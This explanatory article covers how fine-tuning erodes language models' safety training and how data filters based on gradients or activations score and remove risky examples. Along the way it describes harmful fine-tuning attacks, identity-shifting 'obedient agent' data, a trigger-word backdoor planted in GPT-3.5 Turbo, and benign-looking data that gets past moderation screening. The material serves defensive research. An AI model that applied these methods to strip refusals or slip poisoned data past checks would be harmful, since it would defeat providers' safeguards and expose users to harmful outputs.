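# Selecting and filtering fine-tuning data to preserve a language model's safety

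## How fine-tuning erodes safety, and what a data filter does about it

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller dataset for a particular use, such as answering customers' questions or solving school maths problems. Developers of chat models usually give them safety training first, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can then make a model comply with more harmful requests, even when no example in the new dataset looks harmful. This effect is called safety erosion. One defence is a data filter, which scores each training example by how much safety erosion it is likely to cause and removes the worst-scoring ones before fine-tuning begins.

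Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it on their own machines. Companies that keep their weights private, including OpenAI, have sold fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a dataset, the company trains its model on it, and the customer queries the result through the company's servers. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides this process into two stages, safety training by the provider and then fine-tuning on the customer's data. Providers do not usually repeat the safety training after the second stage, according to the survey. Doing so for every customer would take too much computation and might worsen the model's performance on the customer's task. Screening the dataset before fine-tuning avoids repeating the safety training.

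### The evidence for safety erosion

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a small amount of fine-tuning data can erode a model's safety. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on several small datasets, then sent each model 330 harmful requests. They measured a "harmfulness rate", which most later work calls the attack success rate (ASR). It is the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully according to a judge, in this case GPT-4.

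| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 explicitly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 explicitly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "identity-shifting" examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset was used with a different system prompt. Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's interface and took five parameter updates on Llama. The identity-shifting examples are hand-written dialogues with no toxic content, in which the model takes the name "absolutely obedient agent" and begins its answers to harmless requests with a fixed phrase of agreement.

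Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with answers, and people fine-tune on them for ordinary reasons. Fine-tuning on them eroded safety much less than fine-tuning on the harmful examples did. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the erosion worse. In both models, refusals on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than refusals on other subjects.

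Those two models are now several generations old, but the effect persists. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples, which raised its ASR from 6.2% to 75.4%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand did not help much, as a Llama version that received it went from 0% to 85.7%. These figures come from fairly aggressive training of all the model's parameters. The same run lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the experiment partly measured a general decline in the model. With LoRA, which trains only small low-rank matrices added to the frozen weights, 100 examples left the ASR at 2.4%, though 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%.

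Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked Qwen3-8B through fine-tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples. The model's score on a safety scale fell from about 5 to below 1, slowly at first and then steeply. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take sound as input. Guo and colleagues, who studied mid-sized open models, raise the open question of whether the largest commercial models of 2026 lose refusals as readily.

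### Why refusals are easy to lose

Much of a model's refusal behaviour depends on the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of its response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. When the base model, which had received no safety training, was forced to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The safety-trained model and its base model also differ mostly in the probabilities they assign to the opening tokens, and hardly at all further into a harmful answer. The paper's explanation is that nothing in safety training pushes the model to learn to refuse later in a response. People who write example refusals do not write ones that start out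 helpful and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful continuation that training would penalise. Fine-tuning can therefore undo much of the model's safety by changing how it begins its responses. When the chat model was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the opening tokens changed the most, and the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer) rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six parameter updates.

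Later results fit this account. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to restore refusals in a model fine-tuned on 100 examples, which suggests that the model could still recognise harmful requests but had lost the link between recognising them and refusing. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged safety-training method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between positions 20 and 100 of the response, where the effect of ordinary safety training has typically faded.

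### Accidental erosion and deliberate attack

In accidental erosion, an honest user's data happens to weaken safety. For example, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, raised its accuracy on such problems from 20.3% to 33.4% but also raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 2.75% to 11.0%. A developer who checked only the maths score would have missed the loss of safety.

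In a deliberate attack, someone chooses fine-tuning data to remove the model's safety. The attacker may want a model that answers any request. Huang and colleagues also consider a customer who wants to frame the provider by poisoning a model that runs on the provider's servers and then eliciting harmful answers from it.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, the customer controls only the data, while the provider sees the dataset and controls the training. Inspecting the dataset raises privacy and intellectual property questions, as Qi and colleagues noted in 2023. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model independently controls both the data and the training, with no provider overseeing them. An honest developer in that position can run a data filter for their own benefit, but an attacker won't, so filtering against deliberate attacks makes sense only where a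 provider controls access to the weights.

The literature usually assumes, as Huang and colleagues describe, that the provider has one set of harmful questions with safe answers and another of harmful questions with harmful answers, and that neither contains the attacker's own examples. The provider does not know the contamination rate (the share of the uploaded dataset that is harmful), which may be zero. Honest users collect data without regard to the filter, so its performance on common datasets is a fair guide to how well it will work on their data. An attacker, however, may know or guess the scoring method and choose examples that pass the filter.

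Huang and colleagues name two conditions for a successful defence: the model stays safe after fine-tuning (resistance), and it does about as well on the user's task as it would have without the defence (stability). For accidental erosion, a defence only needs to meet both on typical data. Against an attacker, it has to hold on the worst dataset the attacker can find, and its average performance on ordinary datasets is little evidence of that. A good result on a safety test is also weaker evidence against an attacker, who can train the model to behave harmfully mainly when a prompt contains a trigger. Qi and colleagues planted such a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo by mixing harmful examples that contained three trigger words with ordinary refusals. The model answered 4.2% of plain harmful prompts harmfully, and 63.3% of the same prompts with the trigger words attached.

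### What moderation classifiers miss

The obvious way to screen uploaded data is with a moderation classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or not from its content. Qi and colleagues tried several on their 100 explicitly harmful examples. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 21% of the harmful answers, Google's Perspective 17% and the open-source Detoxify 27%, while OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning uploads flagged none of the examples. A better classifier can fix this. GPT-4, with the usage policy in its prompt, gave all 100 examples the highest harm score. But no system they tried, including GPT-4, flagged any of the ten identity-shifting examples.

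Ordinary data poses the same difficulty, even without deliberate trickery by the user. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) removed the examples that keyword matching flagged as harmful from Alpaca and Dolly. From the rest of each dataset, they selected the 100 examples that most resembled a few known harmful ones in the model's internal processing, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on them. The ASR reached 71.0% with the Alpaca selection, compared with 13.0% for 100 random Alpaca examples, and 53.3% with the best Dolly selection, compared with 8.2% for random Dolly examples. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples produced an ASR of 65.8%. The selected examples were often lists, bullet points or maths problems.

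A moderation classifier would not flag a list of holiday ideas, but fine-tuning on one can still make a model less safe. The effect depends on how the example changes that particular model's parameters, which in turn depends on the model's current state. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *DataShield* that after ordinary fine-tuning, a model can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones but is more inclined to comply with any request. If so, training on direct answers can make a model less safe, whatever their subject.

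The same paper tests the moderation classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B as a data filter, ranking examples in harmless datasets by the classifier's estimate that each was unsafe. The ranking had some value. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the 1,000 Dolly examples rated most unsafe raised the ASR to 82.5%, against 37.0% for random ones. But the 1,000 rated safest still raised it to 66.8%, so a provider would have done better to choose examples at random than to rely on the classifier. The 1,000 safest by the paper's own score brought the ASR to 2.0%, below the original model's 12.75%.

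Some of the erosion may not come from particular examples that a better score could pick out. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples that a gradient-based score ranked as least dangerous, and the ASR still reached 52.7%, against 76.2% for random examples. In one version of the model, the examples that another gradient-based score ranked as low-risk led to a higher ASR than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%). They conclude that fine-tuning drift in general is enough to disrupt refusals and that the choice of examples mostly changes the severity. These results do not directly contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who used a different score and trained with LoRA, whereas Guo and colleagues trained all the parameters. If Guo and colleagues are right, though, no filter can prevent all the erosion, because fine-tuning on any data would cause some.

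### The pipeline, with 10,000 examples

Most data filters follow the same steps. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, applied them to 10,000 random examples from Alpaca that they wanted to use to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

1. The defender collects reference examples, small sets of known harmful and known safe examples. Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful prompts and paired each with one harmful answer and one refusal.
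2. The filter gives each of the 10,000 training examples a score by comparing it with the reference examples. Here the comparison uses activations, the internal values that the model computes as it processes text. Other filters compare gradients, the vectors that say how the parameters should change to fit an example better.
3. The scores put the examples in order, from most to least likely to erode safety.
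4. The defender sets a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues dropped the top 20%, or 2,000 examples, a ratio they took over from earlier filters. The alternative is reweighting, which keeps every example but multiplies the training loss of the risky ones by a weight, usually between 0 and 1.
5. Fine-tuning proceeds as it would have done anyway, on the remaining 8,000 examples.
6. The defender runs a safety test and a task test on the finished model.

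The original model had an ASR of 11.0% on the DirectHarm4 test set. Fine-tuning on all 10,000 examples raised it to 61.75%, and fine-tuning on the 8,000 left after filtering raised it to 32.5%. The filter prevented somewhat more than half of the rise, but the ASR was still about three times its original level. The filter removes the same 20% regardless of how much of a dataset is risky, and it helped less on Dolly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the ASR was 79.0% without the filter and 60.0% with it.

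Dropping 2,000 examples also means training on less data, which might lower the ASR by itself. A control run that drops the same number of examples at random would test this. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of filtered datasets does not include one, but a weaker filter in the same experiment gives a rough substitute. The gradient-based method GradSafe also removed 20% of the examples but left the ASR at 58.25%, so the result evidently depends on which examples are removed, not just how many.

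A filter that deleted the whole dataset would preserve safety perfectly, so the task test checks that the model still learns the user's task. It can measure accuracy on held-out problems of the kind the user cares about, such as GSM8K. He and colleagues found that randomly chosen maths problems eroded safety more than random examples from general instruction sets, so a filter may remove the most data from someone trying to build a maths tutor.

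### Attack success rate, judges and test sets

The safety test produces the number on which this literature mostly runs. For a model with parameters θ and a set H of harmful test prompts,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Judge}(x,\,y_\theta(x))=\text{harmful}\big],$$

where y_θ(x) is the model's response to prompt x and the bracketed term equals 1 when the judge labels that response harmful and 0 otherwise. Lower is safer. The word "attack" comes from research on jailbreaks, prompts that people craft to get round a model's refusals. In fine-tuning studies the prompts are mostly plain requests, and the ASR can be high when nobody has attacked anything.

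The measured ASR depends heavily on the judge. The crudest judges look for refusal phrases and count every response without one as harmful. Others are large language models that grade harm from 1 to 5, and authors typically count only the 5s. He and colleagues applied both kinds to the same fine-tuned model and measured an ASR of 95.8% with phrase matching and 66.5% with the grading model. Zhang and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, the moderation classifier that did poorly as a filter. It can still work as a judge because a harmful answer to a harmful question looks harmful.

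Three test sets recur in this research. HEx-PHI (Qi and colleagues, 2023) has 330 prompts, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 harmful behaviours in seven subject categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and misinformation. Its 200 "standard" behaviours are text requests with no accompanying document or image. Lyu and colleagues built DirectHarm4 from 400 direct requests in four categories, which they picked because fine-tuned models tended to fail on them.

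That selection makes DirectHarm4 sensitive, but it also raises the ASRs measured on it. After the GSM8K fine-tuning, Lyu and colleagues measured the same model's ASR as 11.0% on DirectHarm4 and 0.26% on AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful instructions. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how many tokens a model may generate can shift the ASR by up to 30% when the judge matches phrases, and they call comparisons across papers that do not fix this number "effectively meaningless". An ASR is best compared with others from the same experiment, above all those of the model before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on unfiltered data.

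## Scoring examples by the direction of their gradients

A data filter can score an example by computing how training on it would change the model's parameters and comparing that with the change a known harmful example would cause. If the two changes point the same way, training on the example also teaches the model some of what the harmful one would.

### One training step

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the training loss on an example z, a prompt with its response, for a model with parameters θ. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the response. The gradient g(z) is the direction in parameter space in which this loss rises fastest, so a training step moves the parameters the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

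$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,g(z).$$

Now take a harmful reference example h, such as a request for help with a crime and a detailed answer to it. If the step is small, the loss on h changes almost linearly with the parameters (a first-order Taylor approximation):

$$\ell(h;\theta')\approx\ell(h;\theta)+g(h)\cdot(\theta'-\theta).$$

Substituting the training step for θ′ − θ gives the change in the loss on h:

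$$\ell(h;\theta')-\ell(h;\theta)\approx-\eta\;g(z)\cdot g(h).$$

The dot product g(z)·g(h) is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If it is large and positive, one training step on z lowers the loss on h and makes the model more likely to give the harmful answer. If it is negative, the step makes that answer less likely.

### Comparing with harmful and safe references

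He and colleagues took this approximation from TracIn, a 2020 method for tracing a model's predictions back to its training data, and turned it into a safety score. Their default references were ten harmful instructions about illegal activities. They paired each instruction with a harmful answer and, separately, with a safe answer that refuses or explains why it won't help. Averaging the gradients within each group gave two vectors, g_harm and g_safe, and the score of a training example is

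$$s(z)=g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}-g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}.$$

A high score means that a training step on z would lower the loss on the harmful answers more than on the safe ones. Each gradient comes from only the first ten tokens of the response, because these gave more informative gradients than the whole response. This fits the earlier finding that refusals depend on the opening tokens.

The 100-example selections described earlier tested this score and a second one that compares activations, by training on the highest-scoring examples instead of filtering them out. The ASR of 71.0% on Alpaca came from the activation method. The gradient score's selection reached 66.5%, compared with 13.0% for random examples and 34.6% for one pass through all of Alpaca. Later papers sometimes credit the 71.0% to the gradient score, as *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) does. On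 Dolly, the gradient score's selection had the higher ASR, at 53.3% against 31.8% for the activation method.

The safe references proved essential. He and colleagues also ranked examples by similarity to the harmful references alone, then trained on the 100 highest-ranked and the 100 lowest-ranked examples.

| Dataset and references | ASR, 100 highest-ranked | ASR, 100 lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
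| Alpaca, harmful only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca, harmful and safe | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly, harmful only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly, harmful and safe | 53.3% | 17.5% |

With harmful references alone, the Dolly ranking was reversed, so a filter that used it would have removed the safer examples and kept the dangerous ones. He and colleagues suspect that some confounding factor affects this one-sided score. Judging from the formula, one candidate is whatever the average gradients of the harmful and safe references have in common, which cancels out in the two-sided score, g(z)·(g_harm − g_safe). Because both sets of references share the same prompts, the remainder is mostly the difference between answering and refusing.

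A filter keeps the low-scoring examples, so the right-hand column matters more to a defender than the left. Selecting low-scoring examples also worked reasonably well on GSM8K. Training on the 100 lowest-scoring problems gave an ASR of 19.4%, against 41.0% for random problems and 53.4% for the highest-scoring ones. The ASR for the low-scoring selection varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Maths accuracy rose from 18.4% before fine-tuning to 19.2% with the low-scoring selection and 21.0% with the other two.

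The scores partly transferred to other models. Llama-3-8B-Chat reached an ASR of 43.3% after fine-tuning on examples that He and colleagues chose with Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25.9% after fine-tuning on random examples. For Gemma-7B-Instruct, the ASRs were 48.8% and 34.2%.

These rankings depend on small differences between gradients that are nearly at right angles to the harmful ones. List-style examples had an average cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) of 0.05 with the harmful gradients, GSM8K problems 0.01, and random examples about −0.04. Zhang and colleagues argue that gradients contain a lot of noise, which makes this kind of detection less accurate.

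### Gradient size and response length

A dot product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Suppose a model has only two parameters, with g_harm = (1, 0) and g_safe = (0, 1), and a filter must score two training examples, A and B.

| Example | Gradient | Raw score | Gradient length | Score after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
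| B | (4, 3) | 4 − 3 = 1.0 | 5 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |

B looks more dangerous than A on the raw score because its gradient is much longer. A step on B pushes the model almost equally towards the harmful answers and the refusals, whereas a step on A pushes it almost entirely towards the harmful answers. Normalization divides each gradient by its length before scoring, which reverses the ranking.

In real datasets, the oversized gradients tend to come from short responses. He and colleagues normalized the gradients because they noticed that their raw score favoured short sequences. Wang and colleagues trace this bias to the training loss, which is usually averaged over the tokens of the response. The first token tends to have a high loss because many openings are plausible. In a short response, the end-of-response marker also has a high loss because the model predicts more text. A long response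 has many ordinary tokens that bring down the average, while a response of five tokens has few. In Dolly, the 1,000 shortest responses (4 to 9 tokens) had losses between 2 and 12, while the losses of medium and long responses mostly lay between 1 and 4. A high loss produces a large gradient, which inflates the raw score.

Normalization departs from the derivation above, which implies that a larger gradient changes the harmful loss more. The case for normalization is empirical. When Wang and colleagues left it out of their score, the 1,000 examples ranked most dangerous had responses averaging only 12 tokens, and training Qwen3-8B on them gave an ASR of 13.09%, compared with 41.27% for examples from the middle of the same ranking.

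### SQSD

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation (SQSD), a score that uses the total parameter change from a full training run instead of the average gradient of a few reference examples. The computation has four steps.

1. Train two versions of the model to get two directions. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one version on 3,000 harmful examples from a public dataset, either Aegis or BeaverTails. They trained another to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones, using a preference-training method called DPO on the PKU-SafeRLHF-10K dataset. Subtracting the original parameters from each result gives a danger direction V_danger and a safety direction V_safety.
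2. For each training example z, compute the change that one training step would make to the weights. LoRA adds the product of two small trainable matrices, A and B, to a frozen weight matrix W. One step on z changes the combined weights, up to a constant factor, by

$$\Delta W(z)\approx-\eta\,(B_0\nabla_A+\nabla_B A_0),$$

   where A₀ and B₀ are the matrices before the step and ∇_A and ∇_B are their gradients on z. The product of the two small changes is negligible, so the formula omits it.

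3. In each module m (one of the weight matrices that LoRA adjusts), scale the change to length 1, project it onto both directions, and subtract:

$$\mathrm{SQSD}_m(z)=\left\langle\frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert\Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\hat V_{\text{danger},m}\right\rangle-\left\langle\frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert\Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle.$$

   The hats mean that the directions also have length 1.

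4. Add up the results over all modules. A high total means that training on z moves the model more towards the harmful version than towards the safe one.

Like the two-sided gradient score, this score subtracts a safe term from a harmful term. Normalizing each module separately also stops a few modules with large updates from dominating the sum.

To test whether the directions affected safety, Wang and colleagues shifted the original model along each one by varying amounts. Shifting along the danger directions made all three models less safe, and shifting along the safety direction made Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct safer. Llama-2-7B-Chat became safer only with small shifts along the safety direction, probably because it was already very safe.

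The idea behind SQSD came from the Qwen3-8B run described earlier. At each step, Wang and colleagues measured how far the parameters had moved along the danger and safety directions. Early in training, movement along the danger directions grew from 0 to about 6, while the model's safety score fell by only about one point. That movement then slowed, but the safety score fell steeply. Movement along the safety direction stayed near zero throughout. They found the same steady movement along the danger directions for three models and two datasets, and the parameters moved farther with larger datasets.

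They take this to mean that ordinary fine-tuning erodes safety by moving the model towards a harmful state, and that safety fails once the model has moved far enough. The correlation is consistent, but there is another possible explanation. The danger directions and the measured drift both come from supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, so some of the shared movement may be common to all training of that kind. A direction obtained in the same way from harmless data would be a useful comparison.

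### Does SQSD order the whole dataset?

Selecting the worst 100 examples tests only one end of a ranking. Wang and colleagues used the scores to sort 5,000 examples from riskiest to safest, split them into five groups of 1,000, and trained a separate model on each group. If the score measures risk well, the ASR should fall from each group to the next. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on Dolly, using the danger direction from BeaverTails and testing the models on safety questions from CategoricalHarmfulQA.

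| Score | Group 1 (riskiest) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 (safest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD | 71.27% | 29.45% | 10.18% | 7.27% | 2.55% |
| SQSD, danger direction only | 68.36% | 21.27% | 5.82% | 16.36% | 3.82% |
| SQSD without normalization | 13.09% | 31.64% | 41.27% | 16.91% | 0.55% |
| Two-sided gradient score | 3.45% | 28.91% | 38.73% | 22.36% | 15.64% |
| Reward model | 59.82% | 14.91% | 4.55% | 13.82% | 5.45% |

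The ASR fell steadily from group to group in 10 of 12 settings, which combined three models, two datasets and two danger directions. With the two-sided gradient score, it did so in one of six. This is worse than He and colleagues' own results would suggest, though Wang and colleagues' version of the score subtracts two safe averages rather than one. The reward model in the last row, which rates how harmful a text is from its content, also ordered the groups correctly in only one of six settings. It still separated the extremes fairly well, with an average gap of 43.76 points between its riskiest and safest groups, against 49.86 for SQSD.

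The 10 of 12 figure probably somewhat overstates how well SQSD works. SQSD computes the danger term at a checkpoint saved partway through a trial fine-tuning run, and the safety term at the original model shifted partway along the safety direction. Wang and colleagues chose states in which a small change to the weights has a large effect on safety, since the same change can have almost no effect in another state. With a less sensitive state, the ASR of the riskiest group in the table dropped from 71.27% to 38.36%. The researchers normally used the most sensitive checkpoint, but when its scores failed to predict safety erosion consistently, they sometimes used the third or fourth most sensitive instead. They list such a choice for three of the 12 settings, so in those settings they tuned the method on the test results. A defender with a new dataset would have to guess the right checkpoint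 or run the same experiments.

The ordering also depends somewhat on the safety test. On AdvBench, it held in nine of 12 settings. One exception was Qwen3-8B on Alpaca, where the middle group had an ASR of 75.96%, higher than the riskiest group's 70.00%.

Scoring with a small proxy model would take less compute than scoring with the model a company wants to fine-tune, so it matters in practice whether scores transfer between models. Scores from Qwen3-8B put the groups in the right order for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. For the 32B model, the ASR went from 28.91% for the riskiest group to 2.00% for the safest. The order also held between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in both directions, but the scores were less useful. Llama's ASR was 28.00% after training on the Dolly examples ranked safest by Qwen's scores, compared with 4.73% after training on those ranked safest by its own scores.

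### Scores based on gradient size

Two other methods need no harmful references. They use the length of the gradient and ignore where it points.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, start from the same derivation but compare each example with itself. Replacing h by z in the formula shows that one step on z lowers the loss on z by about η times g(z)·g(z), the squared length of its gradient. They call this self-influence, or Self-Inf. A high value marks an outlier, an example that the model currently fits badly. They hypothesize that safety training confines a model to a range of behaviour, and that outliers push it out of that range even when their text is harmless.

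The raw score ran into the length problem. Of the top-scoring examples, over 90% had extremely short answers. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples with answers of fewer than four tokens did make it much less safe, but the model then gave very short answers to everything, which limited both its usefulness and the harm it could do. Guan and colleagues therefore proposed Self-Inf-N:

$$\text{Self-Inf-N}(z)=\log\big(g(z)\cdot g(z)+1\big)+\log\big(\mathrm{len}(a)+1\big),$$

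where len(a) is the number of tokens in the answer. The added term favours long answers outright. If two examples have gradients of the same size, the one with the longer answer always ranks as riskier.

After training on the 100 Dolly examples with the highest Self-Inf-N scores, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 3.71 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, against 1.21 for random examples and 3.40 for examples chosen by the method of He and colleagues. On Alpaca the averages were 3.47, 1.13 and 3.52. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 3.55. Self-Inf-N therefore found examples about as damaging as He and colleagues' method did, without needing reference examples. Finding 100 damaging examples is easier than ranking a whole dataset, though. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Self-Inf-N ordered the five groups correctly in none of six settings. For Qwen3-8B on Alpaca, the group it ranked safest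 had an ASR of 25.82%, against 2.91% for the group it ranked riskiest.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, published in the Findings of ACL, use gradient size directly as a filter during training. For each batch, the method does the following:

1. It computes the loss on every example and drops those more than one standard deviation from the mean, which leaves about 68% of the batch.
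2. It computes the length of each remaining gradient and finds the median.
3. It trains on the examples closest to the median, up to 20% of the original batch.

This drops the examples with the smallest gradients as well as those with the largest. Bach and colleagues found that training on the smallest-gradient examples was even safer, but it reduced task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

The first experiment trained models on 3,000 Dolly examples chosen in different ways. The attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, to 12.7% with random examples, and to 5.8% with examples near the median. The second experiment fine-tuned three models on four datasets in sequence and averaged the ASR over the stages.

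| Model | All data | Random 20% | 20% nearest the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The random column shows that training on less data lowered the ASR by itself, which accounts for nearly half of the improvement for Llama. The rest came from the choice of examples, although the ASR varied widely across stages and runs, with standard deviations of 17 to 23 points for Llama. Average task accuracy was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning for Llama and somewhat higher for the two Qwen models, even though the method discards four-fifths of the data.

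Bach and colleagues also tried gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update without dropping any examples. It lowered the ASR for Qwen2.5 only to 31.2%, about as much as random selection did. They conclude that the damage depends on which examples a model trains on, not only on the size of the updates. To explore why, they checked whether large gradients point back towards the model as it was before safety training. In the final layer, large gradients pointed that way slightly more than mid-sized ones did, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41. There was no effect in the middle layers, so the results only weakly support using gradient size as a stand-in for direction.

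Bach and colleagues found that the examples with large gradients were mostly classification and short-answer questions, where the dataset's terse answer differs from the longer one the model would give. Their filter therefore mainly removes the short responses that Wang and colleagues treat as a source of error. The findings on whether very short answers damage safety are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly by response length alone, and the shortest group, averaging three tokens, gave Qwen3-8B an ASR of only 1.82%. Guan and colleagues found very short answers highly damaging, but they used a different model and only 100 examples. The judge may explain part of the disagreement, since a classifier might not count a one-word reply as harmful. The evidence that gradient size predicts safety erosion is mixed so far, and scores that use direction have given more consistent results.

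### GradSafe and the fixed response

GradSafe, the weaker filter in the 10,000-example experiment described earlier, also compares gradient directions, but Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) built it to detect unsafe prompts. They pair every prompt with the one-word response "Sure" and compute the gradient of the loss on that pair. They found that in certain parts of the model, gradients from unsafe prompts resemble each other and differ from those of safe prompts.

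To locate those parts, they cut each weight matrix of Llama-2-7B-Chat into its rows and columns, about 2.5 million slices. They used only two unsafe and two safe prompts as references, and kept the slices where the unsafe gradients were much more similar to the average unsafe gradient than the safe gradients were. A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity of its gradient to the unsafe references across these slices, and a score above a threshold marks the prompt as unsafe. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, this method beat the moderation classifier Llama Guard, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.755 against 0.635 (1 is perfect). *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that cosine similarity can mislead here because of a "directional bias", and proposes a comparison that ignores the sign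 of the gradients.

Xie and colleagues suggest using GradSafe to screen fine-tuning data. It is a reasonable way to catch openly harmful prompts, but a weak signal for safety erosion from ordinary data because it ignores the responses the model will train on. When He and colleagues rewrote the responses in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, without changing the prompts, the attack success rate after training rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. GradSafe would give both versions of the dataset identical scores because it pairs each prompt with "Sure" instead of the dataset's response.

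Because GradSafe pairs every prompt with a fixed response, a harmful prompt gets the same high score whether the dataset follows it with a refusal or a harmful answer. A filter based on GradSafe would remove both examples, including the refusal that would help keep the model safe.

### What the one-step approximation ignores

The derivation covers one small step on one example, from one state of the model. Real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the gradients change as the model changes. He and colleagues compute theirs only at the start of training, and they suggest using several checkpoints instead. The choice of checkpoint could matter because, in the Qwen3-8B results, the same amount of drift had little effect on safety early in training and a large effect later. SQSD partly addresses the problem by scoring from a later checkpoint, which requires a trial fine-tuning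 run. Its theoretical justification is looser than the one-step argument because Wang and colleagues apply the linear approximation over the whole distance between a starting model and a fully trained harmful one, and the error grows with the square of that distance.

The scores also leave out the training settings, which can matter as much as the data. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the Dolly group that SQSD scored as riskiest produced an ASR of only 13.9% at a learning rate of 1e-5, against 71.27% at 5e-5. A score can still rank examples correctly under one group of settings, but a defender cannot use it to predict how much safety will erode or to decide how many examples to remove.

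Interactions between examples are missing as well. Suppose the model takes a step on z₁ and then one on z₂. Adding their scores, as a filter implicitly does, gives a change in the harmful loss of −η(g₁ + g₂)·g_h, where g₁, g₂ and g_h are the gradients of z₁, z₂ and the harmful reference at the start. Carrying the expansion one order further adds, among others, the terms

$$\eta^2\left(g_h^{\top}H_2\,g_1+g_1^{\top}H_h\,g_2\right),$$

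where H₂ and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives of the loss on z₂ and on the reference. These terms depend on both examples together, so no score that looks at one example at a time can include them. If a dataset contains fifty nearly identical lists, each one gets the same high score, although the later ones will probably change the model less once it has fitted the first few. Guan and colleagues saw something that may be related. The harm from their selected Dolly examples peaked at around 50 to 100 examples and then declined as they added more from further down the ranking. Their explanation is that the larger selections contained more material unrelated to harmfulness.

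Finally, the loss on a few harmful answers is only a proxy for the ASR. The loss measures how likely the model is to produce those particular texts, whereas the ASR counts harmful answers in any wording, to prompts that may not resemble the references. He and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and cite it as one reason they added the safe references.

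## Scoring examples by the model's internal activations

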